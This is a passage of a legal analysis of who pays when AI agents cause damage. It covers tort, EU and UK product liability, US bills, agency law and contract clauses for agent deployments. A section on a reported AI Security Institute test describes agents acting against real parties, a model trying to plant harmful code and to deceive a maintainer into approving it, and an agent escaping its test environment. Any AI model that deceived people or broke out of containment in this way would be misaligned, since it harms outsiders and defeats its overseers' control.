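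The deploying company is usually the easiest party to sue for negligence because it decided what the agent could access. A claimant might show that the logistics company let its agent change temperatures when the agent only needed to book deliveries.

Without proof of carelessness, the deploying company is harder to hold liable in tort. If the agent is considered a tool, contract law treats its order as the company's own, but tort law normally makes a tool's owner liable only for choosing, using or maintaining it carelessly. For example, the owner of a well-maintained van has usually not been negligent if its brakes fail without warning.

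Under English law, a company cannot be vicariously liable for harm caused by its AI, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement. Mishcon de Reya explains that vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by another legal person, and software is not a legal person. The statement makes an exception for duties that a company cannot delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. A company that owes such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm, even if it used the AI carefully. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that US courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to cover AI agents that act for designers or users.

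A claimant suing an agent provider will look for a precaution that the provider should have taken. An essay in Noema argues that AI developers are largely unexposed to such claims, because the claimant must prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the injury. There may be no such precaution for a new kind of failure. A product claim avoids part of this problem, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue product claims over a chatbot app, but only to the extent that they concerned defects in the app. Even if software counts as a product, American product liability normally covers injury and damage to other property, not lost profits.

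The more general a model is, the harder it is to hold its developer liable. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises the UK statement's position: the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but the developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A provider that sells an agent for managing databases would struggle to argue that the deletion of a database was unforeseeable. The developer of the agent's underlying model could make that argument more easily.

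The host may also be a defendant. PocketOS's customers might argue that Railway was negligent in letting one command delete everything immediately. They probably couldn't cite the delay that Railway has since added as proof, because American rules of evidence generally bar the use of a later repair to prove earlier negligence. They would need other evidence, such as the practice of competing hosts.

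More than one of these companies can be liable for the same loss. A narrower token, a more cautious agent or a delay before deletion would each have saved PocketOS's database, so a claimant could argue that each failure was necessary for the loss. In other cases, no single failure is necessary. If 20 companies' badly configured agents together overload a system and corrupt its records, each company can argue that the other 19 would have caused the same damage. English courts can sometimes hold a careless party liable for materially contributing to a loss, and according to the UK statement, there is no reason in principle why they could not do so in cases involving AI.

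A claimant's own carelessness can reduce its damages. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes examples from the UK statement, including ignoring a system's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. A host that kept no backups will probably face the same argument.

Liability is harder to assign when an outsider takes over the agent. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. Developers and deploying companies are similarly unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented it. The comparison fits a criminal who rents an agent to commit fraud, but it is less convincing for prompt injection,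 because the company running the agent knows about this danger and can reduce it. That company should therefore find it hard to blame only the outsider.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or as an online service. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that develops an agent for its own use.

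An agent on the market before that date generally stays under the old rules. But if its provider substantially modifies it later, the modified version counts as a new product. Replacing the model inside an agent could count as a substantial modification if it creates risks that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment.

A claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. This makes it a much weaker defence to say that nobody expected an agent's behaviour.

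The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records. It must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose those records;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

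If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The preamble to the European Union law says that the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this presumption. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The fact that an outsider hijacked the agent does little to reduce the provider's liability. A security weakness can itself be a defect, and a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A manufacturer has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but prompt injection is too well known for that defence to apply. The provider also can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

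The turbine maker cannot claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons have that right. They can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely economic loss. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if its owner also uses it privately.

Suppose an agent deletes a freelance photographer's online storage. Under the directive, she can claim the cost of restoring her holiday pictures but not the wedding pictures she took for clients. If she can restore everything from a free backup, she has probably lost nothing that the directive covers.

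European companies depend mainly on contracts and tort law, which varies by country. For example, French law has no general bar on recovering purely economic loss in tort, while German law usually does not compensate it in ordinary negligence cases.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped businesses more. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, describes it as covering fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it, and it would have made fault and causation easier to prove in some cases.

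British businesses have no equivalent either. According to the UK statement, strict product liability will mostly apply to AI built into physical products. If nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether the product liability rules should cover AI and other software.

### California's rule and the bills in Congress

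Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

If a coding agent deletes a stranger's database, its provider can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose to do it. But the provider can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that its customer left a password that gave broad access where the agent would find it. The claimant must still prove negligence or some other wrong, so the rule doesn't solve the turbine maker's problem.

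The UK statement reaches a similar position through different reasoning. It says it is "highly likely" that a developer or deploying company would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In both places, lawyers will argue about how precisely the company had to foresee what happened. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. An agent provider should therefore assume that unwanted deletions are foreseeable, even if it cannot predict why an agent will make one.

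Several federal bills would go further, but none had become law by early December:

- **The AI LEAD Act** would apply product liability to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, developers could be liable for defective design or inadequate warnings, and deploying companies if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable in contracts between developers and deploying companies.
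- **A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy** would make those who develop or operate AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal law, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).
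- **The CLAIM Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).
- **A draft by Senate negotiators** would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could remove California's rule.

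Bills still pending in Congress lapse when its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing new proposals. A contract signed now should specify what happens if federal law changes who must compensate third parties for damage.

### Can software make its vendor an agent?

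Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. His case has become the main American authority for the argument that a software company can be its customers' legal agent.

Federal employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claim continue, reasoning that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. In her view, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. She also saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person.

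In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim against Workday proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday said its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On June 22, 2026, she let claims under California's employment law continue as well. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were, but she held that it could be directly liable for its own part in the hiring, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026). No court has decided whether the software discriminated.

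Legal agency requires control, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. In *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions and end the contract. Chang would treat a vendor differently if it only supplied a database without scoring anyone.

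On that reasoning, a provider whose agent decides how many bearings to order resembles Workday, while a company that only stores the agent's logs does not. Strangers to the contract need this argument less than Mobley did. Mobley had to call Workday an agent because the federal statutes do not cover everyone who influences hiring. Anyone can be liable in negligence, so the owner of the spoiled vaccines can already sue the provider without arguing that it is a legal agent.

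The logistics company is usually not liable to the owner for its provider's carelessness merely because the provider is its agent. Chang explains that a principal is vicariously liable for an agent that is also its employee, and that some courts require much closer control before they treat an agent as an employee. A software vendor with thousands of customers will rarely qualify. *Mobley* is therefore most useful where a statute expressly covers agents. Elsewhere, it is evidence that judges may consider what software decides as well as who sold it.

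### Proposals for changing who pays

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards, because software has no intentions for a court to examine. They would hold the people and companies behind an AI program to reasonable care in designing, training, supervising and using it. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

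Their approach can lead to two different results for the same accident. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a stranger's records once in a million tasks, and no safer design exists. The deploying company pays if the law treats the agent like a careless employee, but perhaps nobody pays if the law treats it like a product and weighs the design's risks against its benefits, as Ayres and Balkin suggest for badly designed programs.

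The two answers are compatible if they apply to different defendants. The deploying company should pay when a competent human doing the same job would not have made the mistake, because it would have had to pay for an employee's carelessness. The provider should pay if a safer design was reasonable. For tasks that no human does, such as checking thousands of prices a minute, a court would have to compare the agent with other well-run software.

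Under strict liability, courts would not have to make that comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) favours it for high-risk and general-purpose systems because judges know less than developers about what precautions are possible. If the rule applied to deploying companies, the logistics company would have to pay for the vaccines however carefully it had chosen and supervised its agent.

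Strict liability seems harsh on a small company that rents an agent for $20 a month and has no way to find a fault in the model. Supporters can answer that the company chose to use the agent, benefits from it, is easier to identify than whoever caused the fault, and could recover its loss from the provider. But small customers can rarely change a provider's standard terms, so strict liability would need a limit on those terms like the one in the AI LEAD Act.

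American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Using an agent to order bearings would not qualify, but letting one practise hacking with an open internet connection might.

Another idea, developed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in 1970, is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The Future of Life Institute (2023) makes a related argument that AI providers should bear more liability than operators, because providers know how they trained and tested a system. But the cheapest precaution varies from one accident to the next, and in a case like the PocketOS deletion, the legal fees for settling which precaution was cheapest could easily exceed the loss.

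Lawmakers can avoid some of those arguments by choosing the responsible party in advance. The European think tank interface suggests learning from Britain's rules for self-driving cars. When the car drives itself, the person in charge is not criminally liable for how it drives, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. This makes sense for cars because a passenger can do little to make the journey safer, but a company that deploys an agent chooses its permissions, its spending limit and the systems it enters. If a simple rule has to name one party, the deploying company is therefore the better choice for most damage to outsiders, with a right to recover money from the provider if a defect caused the damage.

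Compulsory insurance would make sure there is money to pay for the damage, though it would not decide who is liable. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and can then recover from whoever was responsible. A similar rule for agents would spare an injured host from working out whether the deploying company, the provider or the developer had made the mistake.

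Insurers would find it harder to price coverage for agents than for cars. One faulty update to a popular model could make thousands of agents fail on the same day, and insurers have little history to use in estimating the cost. Lawmakers could limit the insurer's share and cover larger losses from a common fund, as the United States has done for nuclear power. But liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable, so it would not help the turbine maker unless lawmakers also changed the rule on economic loss.

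The most radical proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this status for the most sophisticated robots. An agent with its own money could then owe compensation and pay it, and a victim would not have to trace the people behind it. The danger is that a company could give its agent only $1,000, leaving most of the victim's loss uncompensated if the agent caused $300,000 of damage.

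Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents could require each agent to hold enough capital or insurance to compensate victims. But the money would be what protects victims, and lawmakers could require the deploying company to provide it without creating a new kind of legal person. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) concludes that attributing an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it serves the same practical purpose as personhood. That conclusion is convincing as long as a court can find a solvent company behind the agent.

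### If the UK AI Security Institute's test had caused damage

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for the British government, set several models a difficult hacking exercise. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

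If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had deleted records at 1,000 companies, none of those companies would have had a contract with AISI or Anthropic.

AISI would be the main defendant, because it set the agents to work. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Dunton notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026), so the claim would be against the government. A claim for deceit would probably fail because nobody at AISI intended the agent to deceive anyone or was reckless about whether it would. The companies would have to prove negligence instead.

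AISI's own account would help them. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models but did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of its instructions also wrongly led the agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. In its defence, AISI could say that the configuration was common practice among testers and that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

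AISI also says that it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. This is a weak defence if liability depends on whether acts of that kind were foreseeable, since the exercise was meant to measure how well the agents could hack. It would be weaker still for the next tester, because OpenAI reported in the same month that an agent had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *AI liability enters the real world*, 2026).

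The rule on economic loss would still limit what the companies could recover. A company that had to rebuild its deleted records could argue that AISI had damaged its property. A company that lost sales only because a supplier's website was down would probably recover nothing.

Anthropic would be harder to sue, because it could reasonably expect an expert government body to contain the test. However, it could not easily argue that hacking was an unforeseeable use, because it had let a tester switch off the filters for that purpose. The claimants would need to show that Anthropic had trained the model carelessly, failed to disclose a known danger or failed to set sensible conditions for the test. In a product liability claim, the court would also have to consider whether a version that was not for sale had ever been placed on the market.

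GitHub, which hosts the project, would be more likely to make a claim than to face one, because the agent broke GitHub's terms of service and staff had to spend time removing what it left behind. The maintainer would have a good defence, having been deliberately deceived, and open-source licences usually exclude liability to people who use the software.

Companies that built the poisoned code into their own products could be worse off. The new EU directive exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity, but not a business that puts it into a product it sells. A company that sells a photo app on or after December 9, 2026 could owe European consumers for their deleted pictures even if it had checked the code carefully. It would have to pay them first and then try to recover the money from AISI.

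## Writing the agreement, with a worked loss

Companies let computers order goods from each other long before AI agents existed. Under electronic data interchange (EDI), one company's computer sends documents such as purchase orders and invoices to another's in a fixed format, so nobody has to retype them. In 1990 it was still unclear whether such an order counted as a signed writing, which American law required for most sales of goods worth $500 or more. Trading partners therefore agreed in advance how these messages would bind them. The pump manufacturer and its supplier can do the same for an AI agent.

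### What the EDI agreements settled

The American Bar Association's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* covers sales of goods between American businesses. It came out in June 1990 with a report, *The Commercial Use of Electronic Data Interchange* (1990). The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 19 October 1994* (1994) later provided a European model, and UN/ECE's *The commercial use of interchange agreements for electronic data interchange* (1995) provided one for international trade.

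Under the American model, an order goes through these steps:

1. The parties list the types of message they will exchange, such as purchase orders and invoices.
2. Each party adopts a code as its signature. A message that carries the code is enough to verify who sent it.
3. The buyer's order has no effect until it reaches the computer the supplier has chosen for receiving messages.
4. The supplier promptly sends a functional acknowledgement. This confirms that the order arrived complete and in the right format, but not that its content makes sense.
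5. If the parties have required an acceptance document, there is no contract until the buyer receives it.

The drafters considered a company that has never ordered more than 200 pencils and sends an order for 200,000. They did not count this as a garbled message, because the supplier could read it. They expected the supplier to catch the problem at the acceptance step, where it can review, confirm or reject the order. That works only if a person or well-designed software checks the quantity. If the supplier's computer accepts every correctly formatted order, the acceptance step adds no protection.

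The European model is stricter about errors. A receiver whose security checks detect an error in a message must tell the sender and must not act on the message until the sender replies. If the parties require an acknowledgement, the receiver must send it within one business day and before acting on the message. If the acknowledgement doesn't arrive in time, the sender can cancel the message by notifying the receiver.

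The European Commission also said that companies usually tested EDI by exchanging electronic messages alongside paper documents until the electronic ones proved reliable. A manufacturer can test an agent the same way, by letting it draft orders for a few weeks while a buyer still places them. The manufacturer should judge the agent on many orders, because an agent that handles a case correctly once may handle it differently the next time.

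EDI agreements dealt mainly with whether a message arrived intact and who sent it. An agreement about an AI agent also needs limits on what the agent may do.

The manufacturer also needs two contracts that fit together, one with the supplier and one with its agent provider. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) suggests dividing the risk so that each party is responsible for what it controls. The firm was writing about integrators, companies that build agents into a customer's systems, but the principle suits both of the manufacturer's contracts. The firm acknowledges that the principle has limits, because many failures have causes that no single party fully controls.

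### Permitted tasks and spending limits

The supplier will usually prefer a closed list of tasks, such as checking stock, placing orders and tracking deliveries, because its system can block everything else. The manufacturer may prefer a general permission with a few prohibitions, so that the agent can arrange a return or accept a substitute part without a contract amendment. A closed list is better for anything that spends money or changes records, as long as the parties agree on a quick way to add tasks.

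The supplier's system should enforce the list. Under the American model, a message of a type the parties never listed has no effect unless the receiver justifiably relied on it. If the supplier's system accepts an order of a forbidden kind and the supplier ships the goods, the manufacturer may still have to pay.

A spending limit should include at least a maximum per order and a daily total, because a maximum of $50,000 per order does not stop an agent from placing ten orders of $40,000 in an afternoon. The parties should also decide whether the system rejects an order above the limit or holds it until a person approves it. Holding is usually better for the manufacturer, which may need a large order.

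Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human review of any action that can have legal or financial consequences. Every purchase has financial consequences, so a company that followed this advice literally would save little by using an agent. Reviewing only orders above a threshold is more practical.

A weak clause limits the agent to "reasonable quantities" or "ordinary business needs", which the two companies will interpret differently after a loss.

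### Identity and credentials

The manufacturer can give all its software one key or give each agent its own. A shared key is easier to manage, but separate keys let the supplier tell which agent placed an order and cancel one agent's key without disrupting the rest. For an agent that buys things, separate keys are worth the extra work.

Deciding how precisely to describe the security measures is harder. A general duty to take reasonable care adapts as technology changes, but it is easier to prove in court whether a party followed a specific list. The American model combines the two by requiring each party to use procedures "reasonably sufficient" to ensure that its messages are authorised, including any that the parties list in an appendix. A party that fails to do so may be liable for unauthorised messages, and the model's exclusion of certain damages does not protect it. Two companies using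 agents could adopt the same structure and review the list every six months.

Many contracts contain only a promise to keep credentials secure. To test such a clause, suppose the manufacturer discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday that someone has stolen its agent's key. The contract should state whom the manufacturer must call, how quickly the supplier must cancel the key, and when the manufacturer stops being responsible for orders placed with it. It should also cover copies of the key that the agent provider holds.

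### Attribution

Hosts often want customers to be bound by every instruction that carries the right credential. FIS, a financial-technology company that connects businesses to the SWIFT payment network, has terms of this kind. The client gives FIS a list of authorised people, and FIS and SWIFT may rely on their instructions "without further inquiry" into whether the instructions are accurate or the person had authority. The client must also indemnify FIS against claims connected with its use of SWIFT's services, except to the extent that FIS caused them by breaking the agreement.

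A supplier can make a good case for similar terms, because they let it ship at once without investigating how someone else's agent works. But FIS's clause covers instructions from people on a list, who can usually notice an absurd number. The manufacturer can fairly ask for exceptions for cases where its software may not notice.

A compromise might read:

> An order that carries the agent's credential and is within the limits in Schedule 1 binds the Buyer, unless the Supplier (a) knew or should have known that the order was a mistake, (b) did not carry out the check in Schedule 2, or (c) had received notice at least one hour earlier that the credential was no longer valid.

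The manufacturer should refuse a clause that binds it to every act of the agent "whether or not authorised" unless the clause includes exceptions, and the supplier should refuse one that excuses the manufacturer whenever the agent behaves "unexpectedly".

### Error checks

An error check can be as simple as a rule that holds any order for more than three times the usual quantity until a named buyer confirms it. The parties have to agree on what triggers the check, who carries it out and how long the order waits.

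They also need to decide what happens if nobody answers. The manufacturer will want the order to lapse. The supplier may want to treat silence as approval, because it has reserved the goods and perhaps turned away other customers. For large orders, lapsing is safer, since the manufacturer can order again. For urgent spare parts, the parties might agree that the supplier will ship the usual quantity and hold the rest.

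Finally, the clause should specify who bears the loss if the supplier skips the check, and who bears it if the supplier does the check but misses the error. A sensible rule is that the supplier pays in the first case, provided the check would have caught the error, and the manufacturer pays in the second. Without such a rule, the companies may agree that the supplier broke its promise and still argue about who should pay.

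The most common bad clause is probably a promise that the supplier "will acknowledge all orders", because an acknowledgement, as in the EDI agreements, may only confirm that a message arrived. The clause should also require a person, not the manufacturer's agent, to answer the check.

### Use of further agents

The manufacturer's agent might hand an order to another company's agent. The supplier can ban this, require its consent each time, or allow it if the manufacturer accepts responsibility for everyone it uses. A ban is easiest to police but may prevent the manufacturer from using ordinary services that include agents.

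The EDI agreements offer a good solution. Under both models, each party is liable for the intermediary it uses, though the American clause is optional. The European model adds that a party that requires the other to use a particular intermediary is liable for that intermediary. The manufacturer would therefore pay for mistakes by its logistics company's agent, and the supplier would pay for mistakes by a connector it had required the manufacturer to use.

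The provider's suppliers cause a similar problem. GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA* introduces a free master services agreement (MSA) template from October 2025 for companies that sell agents. It advises them to disclaim liability for outages, price changes and policy changes at the outside services their agents depend on, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. For customers, the National Law Review recommends that the provider's indemnity also cover its subcontractors' acts.

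Both positions are reasonable up to a point. A small provider cannot prevent an outage at Anthropic, but it can decide what its agent does during one and test a new model before switching to it. Mayer Brown would have the parties decide jointly on material changes to model versions, prompts and agent permissions. A customer should be wary of a contract that lets the provider replace the model without notice and also disclaims responsibility for how the new one behaves.

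### Stopping the agent

Hosts want the right to stop an agent immediately for any reason. The manufacturer may have no other quick way to buy parts, so it will want the supplier to give notice and a good reason. The best compromise is to let the supplier act at once if it suspects damage or a security problem, but require it to block as little of the agent's activity as possible. For example, it might block new orders but still let the agent track deliveries. The supplier should also explain its decision the same day and keep accepting orders from human buyers.

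The manufacturer needs a similar right against its agent provider. Clifford Chance warns that customers with older technology contracts may be unable to suspend or override an agent in real time. Mayer Brown recommends deciding in advance who can suspend the agent, reduce its authority, require more human review or return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is useful if an update causes the problem, because the manufacturer can keep using the version that worked.

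Stopping the agent does not necessarily stop what it has already started. The contract should specify whether the supplier holds or ships pending orders, and whether the provider also stops any other agents the manufacturer's agent has created. A stop clause is little use if it can be invoked only by registered letter, or if the only remedy is to end the whole contract. The companies should rehearse a stop before they rely on one.

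### Incident notice

FIS's terms require the client to report a data error "as soon as practicable" after learning of it. FIS must use reasonable efforts to e-mail the client if an interruption lasts 30 minutes or longer. A precise period is harder to comply with than vague wording but easier to enforce, which matters because an agent can place many orders while the parties disagree about what is practicable.

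Companies also disagree about when the reporting deadline should start to run. The host wants to hear as soon as the deploying company suspects a problem. The deploying company worries that an early report will be wrong and that the host will treat it as an admission. They can solve this by agreeing that a report is not an admission, and by requiring a phone call within an hour of a suspicion and a written account within three days.

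If a company reports a problem late, it is fairer to make it pay for the additional damage than to take away all its rights. If the manufacturer notices a wrong order at noon and says nothing until five, and the supplier spends $3,000 on delivery in between, the manufacturer should pay the $3,000 even if the supplier is responsible for everything else.

The weakness of a notice clause is often the address it gives for notices. Bangladesh Bank alleges that its messages to a bank in Manila went unread over a holiday weekend. The parties should name a phone number that someone answers at all hours, and test it.

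### Logs and access to evidence

To work out why an agent placed a wrong order, the companies may need records from three or four places:

| Who holds the records | What they probably include |
|---|---|
| Deploying company, or the user's device | The instruction, the data behind it and any human approval |
| Agent provider | The steps the agent took, the text given to the model and the model version |
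| Host | The credential, the order, any warning and the reply |
| Model developer | Perhaps a temporary copy of what went into and came out of the model |

No single company can reconstruct the whole event. In its ruling for Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who enters Amazon's store. HaystackID, a company that handles evidence for lawsuits, points out that part of the record may be on Perplexity's servers, so if Amazon sued only the user, the company with the best evidence might not be a party to the case.

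In American federal courts, a party has to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". HaystackID reports that the Ninth Circuit generally takes control to mean a legal right to obtain the documents, while some other courts accept a practical ability to get them. If the contract gives the manufacturer a right to the provider's logs, the manufacturer can therefore use them in its own defence, but it may also have to hand them to the supplier.

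Without such a right, the manufacturer or supplier can ask a court to order the provider to produce its records. This takes time, and a federal privacy law may stop the provider from disclosing the content of stored communications unless the account holder consents. A letter asking the provider to preserve its records does not by itself bind a provider that isn't a party to the case. In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, but OpenAI was the defendant. An agent provider might delete the important records on schedule before anyone sues.

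Mayer Brown's list of what to keep includes agent logs, records of which tools the agent used, prompts and system instructions, and the model version. If the provider objects that its system instructions are a trade secret, the parties can agree that the provider will keep them and, if there is a dispute, show them only to an independent expert.

The European EDI model required records to be kept for at least three years, and according to its commentary, most member states' laws required longer, often seven or ten years. Keeping every step an agent takes for that long would be expensive and would mean storing a lot of confidential information. A reasonable compromise is to keep orders and approvals for several years and the agent's detailed steps for 90 days, with a duty to stop deleting records as soon as either side reports a problem.

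Some customers ask providers to keep no data, which protects their business secrets from theft. But if the agent then orders too much, the manufacturer cannot prove that it gave the right instruction. A company that makes this request should store the agent's steps on its own servers.

The European Commission pointed out that anyone checking a digital signature needs the message in the format the sender used. The supplier should therefore keep the original signed request as well as the neat version in its ordering system.

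**What the records prove.** Under the European model, properly kept records are evidence of the facts they contain unless someone proves otherwise. Some hosts may ask for more, such as a clause making their logs "conclusive". The manufacturer should refuse that clause, because an order from a hijacked agent can look normal in the supplier's log.

A promise of "reasonable cooperation" in investigations is not enough if the provider has already deleted the records. The right to logs should also continue after the contract ends, since a serious loss may be why it ended.

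### Indemnities

Agent providers commonly indemnify customers against claims that their product infringes someone's intellectual property. That indemnity does not help a manufacturer whose agent has bought too many bearings. Clifford Chance lists wrong orders to suppliers among the problems that standard indemnities do not cover.

GitLaw's template is based partly on Common Paper's *AI Addendum*, in which the parties fill in the claims they want an indemnity to cover and delete the row if there are none. A customer that overlooks this row may get no indemnity for the agent's mistakes. Under GitLaw's template, the provider covers intellectual-property claims, and the customer covers claims that result from its misuse of the agent, including failure to maintain required human oversight.

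GitLaw's template also classifies the agent as a tool that assists human judgment, and leaves the customer responsible for all business decisions. That description fits an agent that only suggests orders, but it poorly describes one that the manufacturer bought so that nobody has to review routine orders. If the contract requires oversight that neither side expects to happen, the manufacturer could lose its claim against the provider and also owe the provider an indemnity.

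Providers can reasonably argue that they should accept little liability, because the customer chooses the data, the spending limit and the systems the agent enters, and may pay only a small monthly fee. Customers can reply that the provider designed the agent and sees how it fails for everyone who uses it. Under Mayer Brown's principle, the provider would cover claims caused by how it configured or operated the agent, and the customer would cover claims caused by uses it directed.

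The National Law Review advises customers to ask for an indemnity against inaccurate outputs, though it expects some vendors to refuse. If a vendor refuses, the customer can ask for better error detection or human review instead. A manufacturer may benefit more from a check that prevents the wrong order than from an indemnity that covers the resulting loss.

The customer could also buy the finished work instead of the software. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the vendor could run the agent itself and provide a service, and Vorys' *Agentic AI* also argues for contracts closer to service contracts. The vendor would then promise to order the right parts on time. It would charge more for taking on this risk, so the arrangement suits important tasks better than cheap, routine ones.

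Customers should also check whether an indemnity covers only third-party claims. A supplier's demand for payment for unwanted bearings is a third-party claim. But if the manufacturer pays, keeps the bearings and later sells them at a loss, no third party has made a claim, and the indemnity may not cover the loss. The manufacturer needs a separate promise from the provider to cover its direct losses.

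### Liability caps

GitLaw recommends that most agent providers cap their liability at the previous 12 months' fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Providers need some limit, because a company that charges $2,000 a month cannot risk a $5 million claim from every customer. But the fee is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do.

A liability cap based on the agent's spending authority makes more sense. If an agent can spend $50,000 a day and nobody checks its orders at weekends, it can waste $100,000 before Monday. With a cap below $100,000, the manufacturer would bear part of a loss that the contract allows. The manufacturer can ask for a higher cap or, at no cost, lower the agent's weekend limit.

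The parties can also agree on a super cap, a higher limit for particular kinds of loss. They might cap ordinary claims at a year's fees, but claims for deleted data or unauthorised purchases at $500,000. This lets the provider accept more risk only where its customer most needs protection.

Several details can make a cap much lower than it looks:

- A cap equal to fees *paid* in the previous 12 months may be only $2,000 if the loss happens in the second month. A fixed minimum solves this.
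- A single cap for the whole contract may leave nothing for the second incident.
- An exclusion of "loss of data" can remove the main claim against a coding agent. Clifford Chance gives exactly this example, of an agent that deletes a database.
- The provider may argue that the loss on reselling unwanted goods is indirect. The contract should list it as a direct loss.

### Insurance

Until recently, many business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded losses it caused. Insurers call this silent cover and are now reducing it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report finding that American state regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damage. It adds that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

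Insurers are allowed to use AI exclusions, but in July it was still unclear how many would, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to insurers, thinks insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. She also thinks most companies have not bought cover specifically for AI.

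The effect depends on the type of policy:

| Policy | What it normally covers | What is changing |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and some claims such as defamation | Standard exclusions can remove harm arising from generative AI |
| Professional or technology errors | Customers' financial losses from the insured company's mistakes | One insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for some of these policies, while others are adding AI cover |
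| Cyber | Costs of intrusions and some computer failures | Insurers are reviewing how the wording applies to AI agents |

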